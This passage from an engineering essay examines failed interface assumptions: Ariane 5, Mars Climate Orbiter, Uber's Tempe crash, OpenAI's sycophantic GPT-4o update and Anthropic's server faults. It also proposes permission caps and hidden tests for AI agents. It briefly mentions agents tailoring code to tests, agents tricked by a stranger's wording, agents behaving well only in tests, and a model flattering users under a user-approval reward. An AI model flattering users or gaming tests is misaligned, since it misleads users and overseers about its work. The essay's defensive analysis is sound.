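These limits matter most when an agent has a broad task, wide permissions and outputs that nobody can check. Many useful roles have none of these features. If the shop uses a model only to sort messages into "refund", "delivery" and "other", constrained decoding guarantees that the output is one of those three labels. The team can compare the model's labels with an employee's on a few thousand real messages and bound its error rate, as with any other black box. The bound no longer applies once the provider changes the model, but repeating the test takes little work.

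Other tasks are hard to do but easy to check, like writing the machine-checked proofs for the simulated drone. Ordinary code is harder to check, because tests can be wrong or incomplete. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which are harder for an agent to tailor its code to.

Limiting an agent's permissions gives the firmest guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. If the payment system allows the refund agent at most 20 refunds a day of up to $42 each, the shop can lose no more than $840 a day through wrong refunds. That holds even if the provider replaces the model overnight, a stranger finds wording that tricks the agent, or the agent behaves well only in tests. The shop can raise the limit as it gathers evidence that the agent is reliable.

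## Accident reports, incident reports and surveys of engineers

The shop's refund limit works because it requires no assumptions about the model, but most interfaces depend on some assumptions, and engineers often discover the unwritten ones only after something has gone wrong. Accident investigators can examine the code, the recordings and the wreckage, so they can often work out which assumption was wrong and which test would have shown it.

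### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about half a minute after lift-off. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a guidance unit that engineers had taken from the older Ariane 4 almost unchanged.

Part of the unit's software aligned its sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 this part kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it because they preferred not to change software that worked. The failure then unfolded as follows:

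1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4.
2. The alignment software calculated a number that depended on this speed and tried to store it as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large, which caused an error.
3. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.
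4. The failed unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

The unchecked assumption was that the rocket's early horizontal speed would stay within Ariane 4's range. Engineers had looked for variables that could overflow, found seven, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's load below 80% and partly because they believed that those variables had physical limits or a large safety margin. For the variable that overflowed, this was true on Ariane 4. The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody checked the old reasoning against the new rocket.

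The unit also had no safe way to report "unknown", an option included in the theory section's contract for a camera model. The backup protected only against random hardware faults.

The Inquiry Board identified two stages that could have caught the fault. The supplier could have mounted the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals from an Ariane 5 flight. The project also ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights with real equipment, but used a software stand-in for the guidance units. It had planned to include the real units but changed the plan in 1992, because the units had already passed their own tests and the rig could not produce precise enough signals for them. The rig also updated every 6 milliseconds, while the units worked in steps of 1 millisecond.

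The Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought that a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure, which is strong evidence that the omitted test would have revealed it.

### Would a written contract have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the loss of Ariane 5 a reuse error. They argued that the conversion routine should have stated, in the code, the largest value it could accept. They thought such a contract would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because a competent quality team would have checked every use of the routine against its stated limit and seen that Ariane 5 exceeded it. The program could also have checked the limit automatically during testing. Meyer was not a neutral judge, since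 he had designed Eiffel, a programming language with such contracts built in.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract*, replied that this argument requires a whole chain of events, any of which could have failed to happen:

- The engineers thought an overflow was improbable, so they might never have written the limit down.
- They might have written it wrongly. Jézéquel and Meyer's own example checks a number that is already an integer, but the rocket failed while converting a floating-point number into an integer. Their example also sets no lower limit.
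- The supplier's reviewers did not have Ariane 5's trajectory, so they could not have calculated whether the rocket would exceed the limit.
- No test exposed the unit to Ariane 5's flight conditions, so an automatic check would have had nothing to detect.

Garlington concluded that a full system test with the real unit would have revealed the fault without any contract. Robert Dewar, a computer scientist and advocate of the Ada language, also found the case for Eiffel unconvincing, though he agreed that clear interface requirements are valuable. Jézéquel replied to these critics that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new setting.

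By then the two sides were fairly close, and the Inquiry Board's findings support both. The Board wrote that the unit's operating limits should have been stated, as a mandatory requirement, and that this would have exposed the mismatch. But a contract helps only if someone compares it with the new operating conditions, and the partners had left the trajectory out of the document the supplier worked from. I think Garlington has the better argument about this accident, because a closed-loop test with the real unit would have exposed the fault even if nobody had suspected that variable. A written limit is still useful for a part that many projects reuse, because each new team then knows what to test.

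### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter had a written interface specification, but one side didn't follow it. In September 1999 the spacecraft approached Mars too low and entered the atmosphere.

The orbiter steadied itself with spinning wheels and regularly fired small thrusters to slow them. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The specification required newton-seconds, but NASA's investigation board found that the software wrote pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators' software read a push of 10 pound-seconds as 10 newton-seconds instead of 44.5.

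A data-type check would have accepted these values. For the first four months of the flight, the files also had formatting errors, so the navigators couldn't use them. Engineers fixed the format by April 1999. Within a week the navigators noticed that the files seemed to understate the effect of the firings, but they raised the problem by email instead of through the formal reporting procedure. The thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, so tracking could not measure the effect directly.

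The navigators had planned a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. In the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The spacecraft could survive an approach as low as 80 kilometres. Calculations after the loss put the actual closest approach at 57 kilometres.

Testing the ground software on one thruster firing with a known effect could have revealed the wrong unit before launch. The board found no sign that anyone had run an end-to-end test. The spacecraft also calculated the effect of each firing, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The project therefore had two versions of the same calculation running on live data, as in shadow running, but nobody compared them.

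The board named the failure to use metric units as the root cause and listed eight contributing causes, including poor communication, too few navigators and inadequate testing. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* quotes the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, on "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". I think he was right to emphasize the failure to catch the error, because anyone could make such a mistake and the team had five months of warning signs in which to find it.

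### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own driving system to a Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

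| Seconds before impact | Uber's system |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched her label between "other" and "vehicle" several times |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

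The system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. The prediction component therefore kept starting again, usually treating the object as stationary. It depended on stable labels, which the recognition component did not provide. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

In an emergency, Uber's system held back braking for one second, because its engineers worried that false alarms would cause sudden stops. The operator was supposed to take over during this delay, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. The design therefore relied on a second unchecked assumption, that the operator would be watching the road. She had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. Uber had cut the number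 of operators in each test car from two to one about five months earlier.

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them. Uber avoided these interface problems by disabling the simpler system, which could have served as a runtime guard. By contrast, the Air Force left the X-62A's old safety limits in place around the new controllers.

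Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 or 44 miles per hour when the system would have braked, at the limit of the speed range Volvo gave for its pedestrian braking. The result is still credible because Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

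A closed-track test with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk could have revealed these faults before the crash. Uber already used moving dummies to train its operators for that situation. Its experience on public roads was a poor substitute for such a test. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but even if every trip had been automated and made under similar conditions, that many trips without a death would only rule out death rates above about one in 17,000 trips.

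The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, and concluded that disabling Volvo's system without fully replacing it had increased the danger. By December 2018, within nine months of the crash, Uber had solved the interface problem by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command takes priority, so both systems could run together.

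### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version praised users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI began to roll it back three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had changed several things in the training at once. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rests on the assumption that an answer people like is a good answer. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. This is a form of entanglement, and testing each change separately could easily miss it.

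The update passed OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that these testers had been asked to look at tone and style but given no explicit instructions about flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, and later concluded that its offline tests had been too narrow and that it should have paid more attention to the testers.

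A longer live comparison would probably not have helped, because it measured users' approval, which the faulty reward also encouraged. More data would only have made the company more certain that people liked the update. An offline test for flattery could have caught the problem. For example, testers could show the model the same bad business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and measure how much more favorably it rates the plan when it is presented as the user's.

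### Three faults in Claude's servers

A model can also get worse when nobody changes the model. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes them to three faults in the systems that ran the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it worse, and InfoQ (2025) reports a peak of 16% in one hour on 31 August.
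- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- In late August, a change to the code that picks the next token exposed a hidden compiler bug. It affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the three faults caused different symptoms on each, contrary to the common assumption that a model that had passed its tests would behave the same on every server. As a result, users' reports seemed to contradict one another. The faults also overlapped, which made it harder for engineers to trace the problems to any one change.

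The compiler bug had been there for months, hidden by an earlier workaround for a related problem. Engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This is a real example of two faults cancelling out, as those in the camera model and controller did in the swap experiments.

Anthropic tested its changes on benchmarks and released them to small groups first, but these checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rough calculation shows how hard the first fault was to detect. If a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall score by 0.16 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with a usual score of 80%, chance alone moves the result by about 1.3 points. At the 16% peak, the score would fall by 3.2 points, enough to notice, but only if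 the test questions pass through the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems.

### What a collection of failures leaves out

These reports are good evidence of how interfaces fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often. The Inquiry Board noted that reviews in a programme like Ariane 5 resolve thousands of problems, and nobody publishes inquiries into faults that engineers catch in time. I also chose these cases because an assumption had failed at an interface, so they can't show that such failures are more common than others.

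Hindsight makes the missing check look more obvious than it was. Ariane's engineers could have run many tests, and they knew of no reason to pick the one that mattered. In OpenAI's case, the value of the testers' unease as a warning depends on how often testers feel the same about good updates, however clear the warning looks now. If they find half of all good updates slightly off, a rule that stops every such release would block half of the company's improvements.

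The sources also differ in independence. The NTSB had no stake in Uber's product, while NASA investigated its own mission, and OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about themselves. Companies decide how much to explain. Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first account as "relatively thin" but welcomed its second in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. As with the X-62A reports, the companies' admissions of specific mistakes are fairly credible, but outsiders can't check whether the companies left out other mistakes.

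### What engineers report

Surveys and interviews also cover ordinary projects, in which a mismatch wastes a few weeks of work and never leads to an inquiry. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, interviewed 20 practitioners for *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021). They asked about wrong assumptions among data scientists, software engineers and operations staff, and identified 140 mismatches.

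The largest group, 36%, concerned the trained model. Software engineers often received a model without test cases for integrating it, or without a proper description of its inputs and outputs. Another 16% concerned the computers on which the model would run. For example, a data scientist might develop a model on a more powerful machine than the finished product has. These are the same kinds of gap as in the accident reports. The percentages are based on what 20 people remembered, so they are a rough guide to which problems are common and don't measure how many projects fail.

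Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, after interviewing 45 practitioners from 28 organisations. Teams struggled with unclear requirements, poor documentation and unsettled responsibilities. Both studies predate the wide use of language models as components.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 detailed case studies. Of the agents in use, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 70% used existing models with written instructions instead of further training. Most teams had thus kept their agents in narrow, supervised roles, and they named reliability as their biggest challenge.

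Among these teams, 74% relied mainly on people to judge the agent's work. People can catch problems that no test covers, as OpenAI's testers nearly did. But human review is slow to repeat after every update, and if the provider changes the model without announcing it, the change could go unnoticed until someone happens to look. The respondents volunteered, and agents have improved greatly since 2025, so the exact shares may no longer hold.
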